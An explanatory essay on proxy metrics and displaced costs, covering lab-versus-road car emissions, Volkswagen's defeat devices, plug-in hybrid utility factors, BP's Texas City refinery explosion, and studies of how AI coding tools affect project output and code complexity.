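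The gap between laboratory and road results then began to grow again. ICCT (2024) put it at 14.1% for cars of 2022, which Clean Energy Wire (2024) described as an 80% increase in five years. After changing some of their methods, Díaz and colleagues now get only 11% to 12% from the same website for cars of 2021 to 2023. Fuel meters inside the cars show a larger gap, which rose from 18% to 19% over those years. The meters are probably more accurate, because the website's users are mostly private owners and its data miss company cars. On either measure, the gap has grown slowly under the new test.

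The 19% gap greatly understates the effect on climate policy. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average for new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that road emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16% and road emissions by 1%. Almost all of the reduction in road emissions therefore came from people buying battery-electric cars.

### Volkswagen's defeat devices

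A carmaker that tunes a car to the test exploits conditions the rules allow. A defeat device is illegal because it makes the car run differently during a test. Volkswagen used one to hide emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

Diesel cars can remove most of their NOx, but doing so uses up fuel or other supplies. Volkswagen's Jetta had a trap that the engine had to clean with bursts of extra fuel. Its Passat injected a urea solution that had to be topped up.

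In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, fitted portable measuring equipment to a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5 and drove them on American roads. Both Volkswagens had met the American limit of 0.043 g/km on standard laboratory cycles. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads. This showed that a diesel car could be fairly clean outside the laboratory.

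The researchers published their results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars to update their software. Californian regulators tested the updated cars and found little improvement. The company admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

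In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation describing software in Volkswagen diesel cars that detected laboratory tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Outside the test the software weakened the NOx controls, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. The notice covered about 482,000 American cars, and Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. It admitted that supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel that would meet the American limit and attract enough buyers.

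The deception harmed many people, but it doesn't fit the definition of a displaced cost. Compared with the same car running its NOx controls all the time, the software made the road emissions worse without improving the laboratory result. Compared with the same car running weak controls all the time, it improved the laboratory result without making the road emissions worse. In neither comparison did it do both. It was a fraud that concealed a real trade-off between clean air and the costs of fuel, maintenance and better equipment. (Lawful tuning and defeat devices are both adversarial forms of Goodhart's law, but only the second requires a lie.)

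### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed electric share

Plug-in hybrids have opened a much wider gap without any hidden software. They combine a battery that the owner can charge from the mains with a petrol or diesel engine. The laboratory measures emissions in both modes, and regulators then combine the results using an assumed share of electric driving, called the utility factor:

official CO2 = U × (CO2 on battery) + (1 − U) × (CO2 on engine).

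If a plug-in hybrid emits 150 g/km on petrol and none on electricity, a utility factor (the assumed share of distance driven on electricity) of 80% gives an official value of 30 g/km. If its owner drives only 30% of the distance on electricity, the car emits 105 g/km. Each increase of ten percentage points in the utility factor lowers the maker's official value by 15 g/km, regardless of how often the owner charges the car.

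Plötz, Gnann and colleagues explain in *Regulatory adjustments needed for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* that the assumed share of electric driving rises with the car's electric range. This is reasonable in principle, since a bigger battery can cover more trips. A maker can therefore improve the official emissions figure by fitting a bigger battery, regardless of how often owners charge it.

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry meters that record their fuel use, electricity use and distance. The European Commission's first report on the data, in 2024, found that plug-in hybrids emitted 3.5 times as much CO2 as their official figures, according to Electrek's *Yet another study shows plug-in hybrids aren't as clean as we thought* (2024). The excess ranged from 176% in Finland to 287% in Poland. It was 284% in Germany, where companies often lease plug-in hybrids for employees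 who never charge them.

The gap between laboratory tests and road use is larger for later cars. The first two rows below come from an ICCT study of about 920,000 cars, as reported in Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids*. The other two come from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, which Transport & Environment (T&E) published in September 2026. T&E campaigns for electric cars, but its figures come from official meter data.

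| Year of registration | Source | Official CO2 (g/km) | Road CO2 (g/km) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ICCT, via Techno-Science | 37 | 130 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | ICCT, via Techno-Science | 29 | 134 | 4.6 |
| 2023 | T&E | 28 | 138 | 4.9 |
| 2024 | T&E | 24 | 145 | 6.0 |

The ratio makes the change look larger than it was. From 2023 to 2024, T&E's figure for road emissions rose by 5%, while the official figure fell by about 15%. If the official figure had stayed at 28 g/km, the ratio would have reached only 5.2.

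The data are also weakest for the newest cars. Most meter readings come from cars in for servicing, so the sample for each year grows as the cars age. Díaz and colleagues had readings from 54% of the plug-in hybrids from 2021 but only 16% of those from 2023, and they warn that the 2023 sample may contain too many expensive models. However, the Commission's early estimate of 3.5 for the 2021 cars changed little as the sample grew, and only a very large error could account for a ratio of 6.

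The main cause of the gap is that people drive plug-in hybrids on electricity much less than the formula assumes. ecomento's *Studie* (2025), a German article on an earlier T&E analysis, gives an assumed share of 84% and a real share of 27%. Plötz and colleagues found 27% to 31%, and Techno-Science reports a figure close to 20% from the ICCT, so the real share depends somewhat on what counts as electric driving. Charging more often would not close the whole gap. T&E calculated that plug-in hybrids emit 68 g/km even in electric mode, because the engine often starts to assist the electric motor.

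### Whether the rating displaced emissions

Official emissions fell while road emissions rose, but this is a displaced cost only if both changes have the same cause. A bigger battery could be that cause, since it lowers the official figure by raising the assumed share of electric driving, and it adds weight that the engine has to move. Techno-Science reports that longer electric range did not lead to more electric driving in the ICCT's data, and that the electric share fell. But averages can't separate the effect of battery weight from that of larger cars or different buyers.

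The case is stronger for a maker's whole fleet. Suppose its petrol cars have an official value of 130 g/km but emit 155 g/km on the road. The maker can meet the fleet-average limit of 93.6 g/km by selling some battery-electric cars, which count as zero, or by selling plug-in hybrids that match T&E's 2024 averages of 24 g/km officially and 145 g/km on the road.

| Cars sold alongside petrol cars | Share of sales needed | Official average (g/km) | Road average (g/km) |
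|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-electric | 28% | 93.6 | 112 |
| Plug-in hybrid | 34% | 93.6 | 152 |

Both fleets comply, but the one with plug-in hybrids emits about 36% more. It emits barely less than a fleet made up entirely of petrol cars, which would average 155. If the plug-in hybrids had an official value of 100 g/km, no number of them would be enough, and the maker would have to sell some battery-electric cars. (These averages count only exhaust gas and leave out emissions from generating electricity.)

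In this example, the displaced cost is the extra CO2 compared with meeting the same limit using battery-electric cars. This comparison is fair only if the maker could have sold enough battery-electric cars. If its customers would otherwise have bought petrol cars, the plug-in hybrids reduced emissions, but not by much. T&E puts their road emissions 14% below those of conventional cars.

According to ecomento, T&E estimated that drivers also pay over €500 a year more for fuel and other running costs than the official figures imply. They spend more than they expected when they bought the car, but they might have spent even more on fuel with an ordinary petrol car.

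### The revision and industry's objections

The EU decided in 2023 to lower the assumed electric share in two steps, the first of which took effect in 2025. One News Page's *Car firms defend PHEVs amid evidence of high CO2 output* gives the ICCT's calculation for one BMW X1, whose official value would rise from 40 to 96 g/km in the first step and to 122 g/km in the second. T&E expected real emissions to remain 18% above the official figures after both steps, about the same gap as for ordinary cars.

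The second step was due to begin with newly approved models on 29 November 2026. A day earlier, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The Commission said this would give makers time to improve their cars and encourage longer ranges. From 2030, it would regularly update the assumed share using road data. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and a committee is due to vote on 8 December.

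In March, Källenius and Zink (2026) had asked the Commission's president for a freeze on behalf of Europe's carmakers and their suppliers. In their letter, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, they argued that tighter rules would threaten jobs and investment, and would push most plug-in hybrids over the 50 g/km limit for various incentives. These are real harms, but they are reasons to subsidise or protect the industry, and have no bearing on whether the official figure is accurate.

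Their technical argument is that the cars are improving. The average electric range of new plug-in hybrids reached 78.4 km in 2024, around 10 km more than in 2023. Yet in T&E's comparison, average road emissions rose over the same period. Longer range may help owners who already charge their cars, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect it to change the habits of those who don't. The 80 km condition therefore rewards longer range, which has lowered official emissions but not emissions on the road.

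Källenius and Zink also point out that the electric share varies from around 15% in Romania to almost 50% in Scandinavia, and argue that governments should provide more chargers and cheaper electricity. That would probably help, but even the Scandinavian figure is far below the 80% or so that the old formula assumed, so their own evidence supports lowering that assumption.

The German carmakers' association (VDA) says in *Plug-in Hybrid Electric Vehicles* that most owners drive mainly on electricity. This is hard to reconcile with the meter data. If all the cars covered the same distance and the average electric share was 27%, at most 54% of them could have reached 50%, and only if the rest never used electricity.

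VDA proposes a better approach, in which the car itself encourages charging. The car would warn a driver who had not charged it to a set level within a certain distance, and would eventually reduce its own performance. Unlike a freeze, this could reduce real emissions. But it would mainly affect people who never charge, and an owner could meet the requirement with an occasional charge.

### Road tests and on-board meters

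After the Volkswagen scandal, Europe added a road test for NOx and fine particles. Testers attach portable equipment to the car, much as the West Virginia researchers did, and drive on public roads. Software that detects the laboratory's fixed schedule can no longer hide high emissions. The rules initially allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, and later lowered this to less than 1.5 times. A car that is clean only in the laboratory is now much less likely to pass, although the road test still covers only a certain range of temperatures and driving styles.

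A single road test works less well for CO2 because the result depends heavily on hills, traffic, load and speed, and the fleet limit needs figures that can be compared between makers. National authorities must also test cars already in use to check their official CO2 values, according to a report by the European Commission. These checks can catch a maker that declared a false laboratory result. They don't help if the result is correct but the laboratory cycle, or the assumed share of electric driving, is unrealistic.

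On-board meters solve much of this problem by recording every trip over a car's life. The latest data from the European Environment Agency cover 9.9 million cars and vans. Mechanics usually collect the readings during servicing, and since 2023 inspectors have also collected them if the owner agrees. New models approved from 29 November 2026 must send their readings to the maker wirelessly, which should give regulators larger samples sooner.

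At present, the meters are a counter-metric without an enforced limit. They revealed the plug-in hybrid gap within a few years, but a maker whose cars have high emissions on the road faces no penalty as long as its official average is low enough. The Commission must publish a method by the end of 2026 for using the readings to adjust makers' averages from 2030, and must assess whether this is feasible. Díaz and colleagues want to start as early as 2027, by lowering a maker's future targets in proportion to any growth in its gap. That would remove most of the benefit of further tuning to the test but leave the existing gap in place, so a realistic assumption about electric driving would still be needed.

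Carmakers could reasonably object that they don't control how people drive or charge their cars. Averaging over thousands of cars removes differences between individual drivers, but a company that sells mostly in countries with few chargers would still do worse. Regulators could allow for this by comparing each carmaker's cars with others in the same country.

Penalties based on the meters would also give vehicle makers, who supply the meters, a reason to want low readings. They must show that the meters are accurate before a model goes on sale and again in later production checks. Drivers' own fuel records, which the ICCT used before the meters existed, would provide an independent check.

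## Refinery safety: injury rates and the Texas City explosion

On-board meters revealed the gap in car emissions within a few years because every journey adds data. Refinery explosions, by contrast, are so rare that a refinery can become much more dangerous while its managers' usual safety figures improve. This happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180.

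### Personal safety and process safety

BP's managers mainly followed figures on personal safety, which means preventing accidents such as falls, cuts and vehicle collisions. These accidents usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means keeping flammable, toxic or high-pressure material inside the equipment. It depends on sound pipes, working gauges and alarms, trained operators and regular inspections. A process safety failure can kill many people at once, but a refinery may go years without one.

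American companies track a recordable injury rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. A refinery with 1,800 workers and 20 such injuries in a year has a rate of 1.1. The official rate leaves out deaths. BP's version included deaths but counted each one the same as any other recordable injury, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

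### How the tower overflowed

The accident happened while operators were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated light liquids from heavier ones.

1. Operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed.
2. The level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet. It showed the level falling while the liquid rose to 158 feet. One high-level alarm had sounded early that morning, but a second one failed.
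3. Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower and ran down it. The weight of the liquid in the pipe raised the pressure at the bottom, and three relief valves opened for six minutes.
4. The valves emptied into a drum with a stack open to the air, a design from the 1950s. The drum overfilled, and liquid shot out of the stack.
5. The liquid evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

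All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum. Financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) estimated that about 7,600 gallons escaped in just under two minutes. It also found that the gauge's calibration came from data sheets that had probably not changed since 1975.

### Budget cuts and warnings

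BP took over the refinery in 1999, when it merged with the American oil company Amoco. In 2002 BP analysed why the refinery was in such poor condition. The first four rows below come from that analysis, and the last comes from the report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, James Baker.

| Item | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
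| Capital spending | 1992–2000 | −84% |
| Capital spending on health, safety, environment and safe operation | 1992–2002 | −78% |
| Fixed costs | 1992–1999 | −52% |
| Maintenance spending | 1992–1999 | −41% |
| Training staff | 1997–2004 | 30 to 8 |

These percentages depend on the starting year, and Amoco made many of the cuts. But BP's analysts concluded that the refinery's problems were "clearly linked" to a decade of lower maintenance spending. After the merger, BP's chief executive ordered refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, and Texas City came close to that target. One refinery manager in the group thought the cut unsafe and refused to make it in full.

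Some of the savings affected the unit that exploded. The refinery cut the number of control-room operators in that area from two to one, then gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. In 1993 Amoco dropped a $400 million plan to replace all its open stacks. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the unit's stack to a flare, which burns off escaping gas safely, but managers chose a cheaper option.

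A benchmarking firm reported that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries. Part of the spending was high because equipment kept breaking down, and the firm's figures ranked the refinery 79th out of 82 in the country for the time its equipment was available to run. In 2004, managers treated the high spending as waste and set a goal of closing the 25% gap with similar refineries, which would have meant cutting repairs at a plant that was already failing.

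There were warnings from 2002 onwards. That year a new site director found the equipment "in complete decline", and a study found more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years. Three major accidents in 2004 killed three people and caused a $30 million fire. A safety plan dated 15 March 2005 said that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the tower overflowed, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

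### What the injury rate contributed

The refinery's injury rate improved while its condition worsened. In July 2004 managers reported their lowest injury rate ever. But unplanned releases of material from equipment, which engineers call losses of containment, rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004.

This meets the first two conditions for a displaced cost, but the third is doubtful because preventing falls does not cause pipes to corrode. Personal and process safety may have competed for attention, since a behaviour programme at the refinery produced 48,000 safety observations in 2004 but seldom covered equipment or management. Nobody has established how staff would otherwise have spent that time.

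The bonus scheme provides better evidence of competition between tasks. Until 2003 it rewarded the refinery for completing process-safety tasks, such as repairs prompted by earlier accidents. BP then removed that measure, and the proportion of these tasks completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process-safety manager linked the decline to the change in the scheme. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this response when pay stops covering one of several tasks. However, the evidence comes from a single refinery with no comparison group, and tight budgets could also have slowed the work.

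Cost is much more likely than the injury rate to be the proxy that did the damage. It accounted for 50% of the bonus, while safety accounted for 10%, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. Under heavy pressure to cut costs, the refinery spent less and its equipment deteriorated, which BP's own analysts blamed on the lower spending. This shifted the harm to rare accidents, and to whoever would be managing or working at the refinery when one happened. Consultants surveying the site found that managers felt more able to skimp on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

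The injury rate mainly gave BP false reassurance. The company used it as a check on unsafe cost-cutting, but it measured personal injuries rather than the risk of a major accident. BP's head of refining safety told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that the metric changed a decision, although nobody can know whether intervention would have prevented the explosion.

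BP had reason to know that counts of lost working days were a poor guide to process safety. Its own safety engineers, including the process-safety manager at Texas City, had written this after three accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000.

The same metric weakened outside supervision. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, concentrated on sites with high injury rates. Between 1995 and the explosion, its national programme of planned, comprehensive process-safety inspections included no refineries, so hardly anyone enforced the legal minimum standards for process safety. OSHA later found 301 violations at Texas City and imposed a $21 million fine.

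### Other causes, and how far the reports agree

Several causes of the explosion had little to do with injury statistics. Operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The control room received an instruction by telephone about where to send the liquid, and nobody logged it. Managers allowed the restart although staff had reported faults in the level gauge and other equipment. The old stack and the gauge's outdated setting long predated BP's bonus scheme.

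BP's own investigation put more weight on mistakes by its staff. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reported that the company named employees' failure to follow procedures as a critical factor. The Chemical Safety Board accepted that operators made mistakes but attributed the disaster to failures at every level of the company. The Board's explanation is more useful, because replacing the operators would have left the same gauge, stack and trailers in place.

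The Baker Panel agreed that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for good process safety. It was more cautious about the role of cost-cutting, saying it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources from safety to save money. BP had also told the panel not to look for the root causes of the explosion. The two reports are compatible, because spending cuts can make a refinery dangerous without anyone intending it.

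BP's managers knew about many of the hazards, and in 2004 the refinery's leaders told a senior executive that relying on people instead of new hardware would save capital but could increase risk. However, the Chemical Safety Board found that executives cut budgets without assessing the effect on safety. Because they had not weighed the added risk against the savings, the risk was a displaced cost rather than an accepted trade-off.

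### Rasmussen's unseen boundary

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had described this kind of decline eight years earlier, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's working practices as a point that moves within three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and an accident. Managers push practices towards lower cost, and workers look for ways to do the job with less effort. Both pressures move the point towards the accident boundary.

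People seldom notice that they are approaching that boundary, because dangerous plants have several layers of protection. If one layer fails, another usually prevents an accident, so a shortcut that removes a layer appears harmless. Everyone involved may be acting sensibly on the information they have. Eventually an ordinary variation in how people work takes the organisation over the boundary.

The restarts at Texas City fit this description closely. Operators habitually overfilled the tower because a loss of flow could damage a furnace. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of restarts, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. None of those restarts ended in disaster, so the practice came to seem normal.

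Rasmussen thought safety campaigns worked only while they kept countering the pressure to reduce cost and effort. He thought it was better to make the boundary of safe operation visible and teach people to recognise it. At Texas City, a level gauge that covered the tower's full height would have made that boundary visible.

The model's weakness is that it provides no way to measure a plant's distance from the boundary, and after an accident almost any history can be described as a drift towards that boundary. A fair test would include plants that faced similar pressure and did not explode. BP's four other American refineries offer a rough comparison. The Baker Panel found weaknesses at all of them, but in 2005 Toledo had 99 losses of containment and none of the other three had more than 17. Pressure from head office alone therefore doesn't explain Texas City's condition. The refinery was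 also larger, older in parts and badly run down before BP bought it.

### A forest planted for the best average

Rare disasters can also result from flawless optimisation. Carlson and Doyle show this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a simple model of a forest. A forester plants trees on a grid, and then one spark lands at random. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The forester can leave gaps as firebreaks, but each gap means fewer trees. The forester tries to maximise the yield, the average share of the grid with trees still standing after the spark.

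Sparks are more likely in some places than others. The best plan puts many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare, which leaves some very large patches of unbroken forest. In Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, there is an exact version of this result. In a patch of area s, the expected loss per unit of area is p·s, where p is the local density of sparks. The firebreaks cost 2c/√s per unit of area, where c depends on how much forest each length of firebreak uses up. The total is smallest when

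s = (c/p)^(2/3).

If sparks are 1,000 times rarer in one part of the forest, the best patches in that part are 100 times as large. Most fires are then small, but a few are enormous. In this model, fires above a given size become only about 32 times rarer when that size increases tenfold. Such large fires would be far rarer if fire sizes followed a normal distribution.

The optimised forest is also fragile. A gap in a firebreak lets a fire spread into the next patch. If sparks begin to fall evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones. Carlson and Doyle call such systems highly optimised, because they tolerate the hazards their designers planned for but are very sensitive to flaws and surprises. They stress that the model does not realistically represent any particular system. The size distribution of real forest fires, for instance, has an even heavier tail.

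Yield includes the losses from every fire, even the largest, so it isn't missing an attribute in the way Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. However, it doesn't measure how those losses are distributed. A town that depends on one forest would care about that distribution, though an investor with small shares in a thousand forests might reasonably care only about the average.

### The price of avoiding ruin

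Newman and colleagues replaced average yield with a measure that penalises large losses more heavily. If a fire destroys a share s of the forest, its utility is

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α.

When α is 1, the forester maximises yield. Lower values make the forester more averse to large losses, and when α is negative, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. Losing 90% of the forest is nine times as bad as losing 10% when α is 1, but about 2,700 times as bad when α is −3.

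In a simulated forest of 128 by 128 sites, ordinary optimisation gave an average yield of 0.904. The yield fell to 0.900 with α at −3 and to 0.888 with α at −5, the more cautious design, a reduction of less than 2% in both cases. Large fires became much rarer, and total losses disappeared.

The loss in yield is small because yield barely changes near its maximum when the design changes slightly. Steps further from the maximum reduce it more. Moving from the ordinary design to α = −3 reduced yield by 0.004, and moving on to −5 reduced it by another 0.012.

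Newman and colleagues warn that avoiding ruin could require a larger sacrifice in other models, or where firebreaks are expensive. They expect their design to hold up better against flaws and changes in where sparks fall, but they did not test this.

The plan to replace Texas City's open stacks would have cost $400 million. For an owner who counted only average financial losses, that was worthwhile only if it removed at least a 27% chance of a $1.5 billion disaster. This calculation leaves out the value of lives, and a cautious owner would have paid for the plan even if the chance were much lower. Repairing the gauge and keeping people away from the unit during the restart would have cost very little by comparison. Every death occurred in or around the trailers, so the refinery could probably have prevented the deaths without any noticeable loss of profit.

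### What injury rates can and cannot show

The industry continued to cite injury rates as evidence of refinery safety after the explosion. Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* describes a union survey in which 90% of 51 refineries reported at least one hazard like those at Texas City, such as open stacks or trailers near dangerous units. An adviser at the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, replied that refineries had only 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2008, compared with 5 in manufacturing as a whole. Both claims could be true, because a refinery can have few injuries and still have these hazards.

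The injury rate is also a noisy measure of personal safety at a single site. At 1.1 injuries per 100 workers, a refinery with 1,800 workers would average about 20 injuries a year. In most years the count would vary between 12 and 29 by chance alone, so the rate could halve without any real improvement in safety.

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021), Matthew Hallowell and colleagues examined 17 years of records from construction and related industries. They attributed 96% to 98% of the variation in recordable injury rates to chance and found no discernible association between those rates and deaths. Deaths are rare enough that a weak association would be hard to detect, and the study was not specifically about refinery explosions. Its findings are still strong evidence against basing bonuses on a one-year change in the injury rate.

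Counting disasters directly works no better. If a refinery has a 2% chance of a major explosion each year, it has a 90% chance of going five years without one. If the annual risk rises to 8%, it still has a 66% chance. Managers who rely on explosion counts will therefore usually miss a fourfold increase in risk.

### Process-safety indicators

The Chemical Safety Board asked the industry to develop indicators that would show a problem sooner. The American Petroleum Institute responded in 2010 with a standard called Recommended Practice 754, which sorts indicators into four tiers:

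- Tier 1 counts the most serious losses of containment.
- Tier 2 counts less serious ones.
- Tier 3 counts events that test a plant's protections, such as a tower filling above its safe limit.
- Tier 4 covers routine work such as inspections, training and completing safety tasks.

Lower-tier events are more common than explosions, so they provide more data. The restarts at Texas City that involved overfilling would have appeared in Tier 3 for years before the explosion.

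BP's records suggest that some indicators warn of danger much better than others. Losses of containment gave warning at Texas City, but overdue inspections did not, because the reported total fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004. The Baker Panel also found that refineries counted overdue inspections differently. The Whiting refinery's piping backlog in 2003 was 442 if counted by piping system and 68,164 if counted by individual measuring point. Cherry Point reported almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found problems with its testing intervals and record-keeping and did not believe the figures reflected its real condition.

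There is little evidence that the new indicators have reduced accidents. ISHN's *US Chemical Safety Board report marks 20th anniversary* lists them among the improvements that followed the explosion, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) records that 25 of its 26 recommendations are closed, but neither fact shows that refineries became safer. Ten years after the explosion, The Texas Tribune found that deaths at American refineries had barely slowed. In 2022 a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, caused a fatal fire at the Toledo refinery, one of the five the panel had examined.

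These results don't prove that the indicators failed, because refinery deaths also include falls and other personal accidents, and nobody knows how many fires there would have been without the indicators. A better study would check whether refineries with more Tier 2 and Tier 3 events in one period have more Tier 1 events in the next.

Paying managers for good scores on the new indicators could lead staff to record safety tasks they hadn't done. The bonus for completing safety tasks at Texas City seems to have helped while it lasted, but investigators found that staff there had marked critical steps in the restart procedure as complete without carrying them out.

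## AI coding tools: project speed and code complexity

Neglected maintenance took years to make the Texas City refinery dangerous. Software projects can build up a similar burden within months, because AI coding tools let developers quickly add code that someone then has to maintain. Researchers have measured the tools' effects on output and code quality, and the evidence that output rises is much stronger than the evidence that code gets worse.

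### Measuring output and technical debt

Programmers keep a project's code and a record of every change to it in a repository. The usual measures of output come from that record: lines added, commits (saved sets of changes) and merged pull requests (proposed changes that the project has accepted). None of them measures technical debt, the extra work that quick changes leave for later.

For example, a developer who needs a second type of invoice can copy the code for the first type and edit the copy. This is quick, but someone will then have to make every later change to invoices twice.

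Nobody can observe future work directly, so researchers estimate it with a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Several studies of AI tools use one called SonarQube, which supplies three measures:

- Static-analysis warnings point to possible bugs, security holes and maintenance problems. Some are false alarms.
- Cognitive complexity estimates how hard code is to follow. Each loop or condition adds a point, and nesting one inside another adds more. A loop followed by a condition scores 2, but a condition inside a loop scores 3.
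- Duplicate line density is the percentage of lines that repeat other parts of the code.

These measures are proxies too. A complicated piece of code that nobody ever needs to change costs very little.

### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant that can edit many files at once, run commands and fix its own errors. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied Cursor's effect on open-source projects. The study found 806 repositories containing a Cursor configuration file and treated the file's first appearance as the date of adoption. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

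A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because projects that try new tools may be growing quickly anyway. He and colleagues therefore matched the adopters with 1,380 repositories that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and a similar age and history of activity. (The main analysis used 801 of the adopters and 1,172 of the others.)

They compared the groups using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that adopters go from 100 warnings to 150, while matched projects go from 100 to 120. The adopters would probably have gained 20 warnings anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 30. Because projects adopted Cursor in different months, the researchers needed a more elaborate version:

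1. They fitted a model to all the months in which a project had not yet adopted Cursor, or never did. It allowed for each project's usual level, for changes that affected every project in a given month, and for factors such as the project's size.
2. They used the model to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor.
3. They averaged the differences between the actual and predicted figures.

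The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if nobody had adopted Cursor. Nobody can test this directly, but the groups' trends did not differ significantly before adoption.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, and made 55% more commits. These gains had disappeared after two months, but the increases in warnings and complexity lasted. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the changes were:

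| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |
| Duplicate line density | +7.0% | No |

(The paper's discussion gives the rise in complexity as 25%, which does not match its own results.)

Most of the new warnings were about naming, leftover code, complexity and style, but more serious kinds also increased. In a sample of warnings from the adopters, new security warnings rose from 1.8 to 3.8 per project per month, and new warnings about faulty logic rose from 7.6 to 9.7. This part of the study had no control group.

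The increases in warnings and complexity were larger in projects where Cursor's users had made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused them. However, both increases depend on the statistical method. He et al. also tried a method that estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters before averaging. It confirmed the rise in lines added, but put the changes in warnings and complexity at −10% and −4%, neither significantly different from zero.

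He and colleagues suggest that this method was too imprecise to detect a real effect, because many of the monthly groups were small. But imprecision can't fully account for the result, because the two methods differ by more than chance would easily explain. This method's 95% confidence interval for complexity runs from about −23% to +20%, while the main method's starts at about +27%. The methods also adjust differently for changes in a project after adoption, and He and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on which is better. The rise in complexity is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

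### Whether debt caused the slowdown

He and colleagues suspected that the new technical debt had slowed the projects down again. This is difficult to test because fast development can also make code more complex. They used the generalised method of moments, with values from two and three months earlier, to isolate changes in complexity that the current month's activity could not have caused. They then estimated how those changes affected output in the following month.

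The paper's coefficients imply that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by about 39%, and that doubling its warnings reduces them by about a third. The paper's text gives larger reductions, 64.5% and 50.3%, which the coefficients do not support. With everything else held constant, using Cursor increases lines added by 184%.

On these estimates, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce lines added by only about 22%, far too little to cancel the gain. He et al. calculate that cancelling it would require complexity to increase by about 300%, or warnings by about 500%, which they consider unlikely. They think many developers were excited by Cursor at first, became frustrated when it struggled with harder tasks, and then used it less. Output did remain higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files. This supports their explanation,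 although developers may also edit those files more when they are busy. Technical debt probably explains only a minor part of the slowdown, so the paper's description of a "self-reinforcing cycle" seems too strong.

Most of the extra warnings seem to have come from having more code, so a project that had grown as quickly without Cursor might have had just as many. In the same models, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings after allowing for the size of the codebase, but it still increased complexity by about 9%. The extra complexity is better evidence of a displaced cost, because growth alone doesn't account for it.

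### Autonomous agents

Newer tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin can write an entire pull request with little supervision. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same main method to projects that had received at least ten pull requests from such agents. It separated projects with no sign of earlier AI tool use from those that had already used an AI code editor.

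| | No earlier AI tool | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Projects using agents | 401 | 117 |
| Matched projects | 606 | 73 |
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

The paper's headline increases, 18% for warnings and 39% for complexity, are roughly the averages of the two columns.

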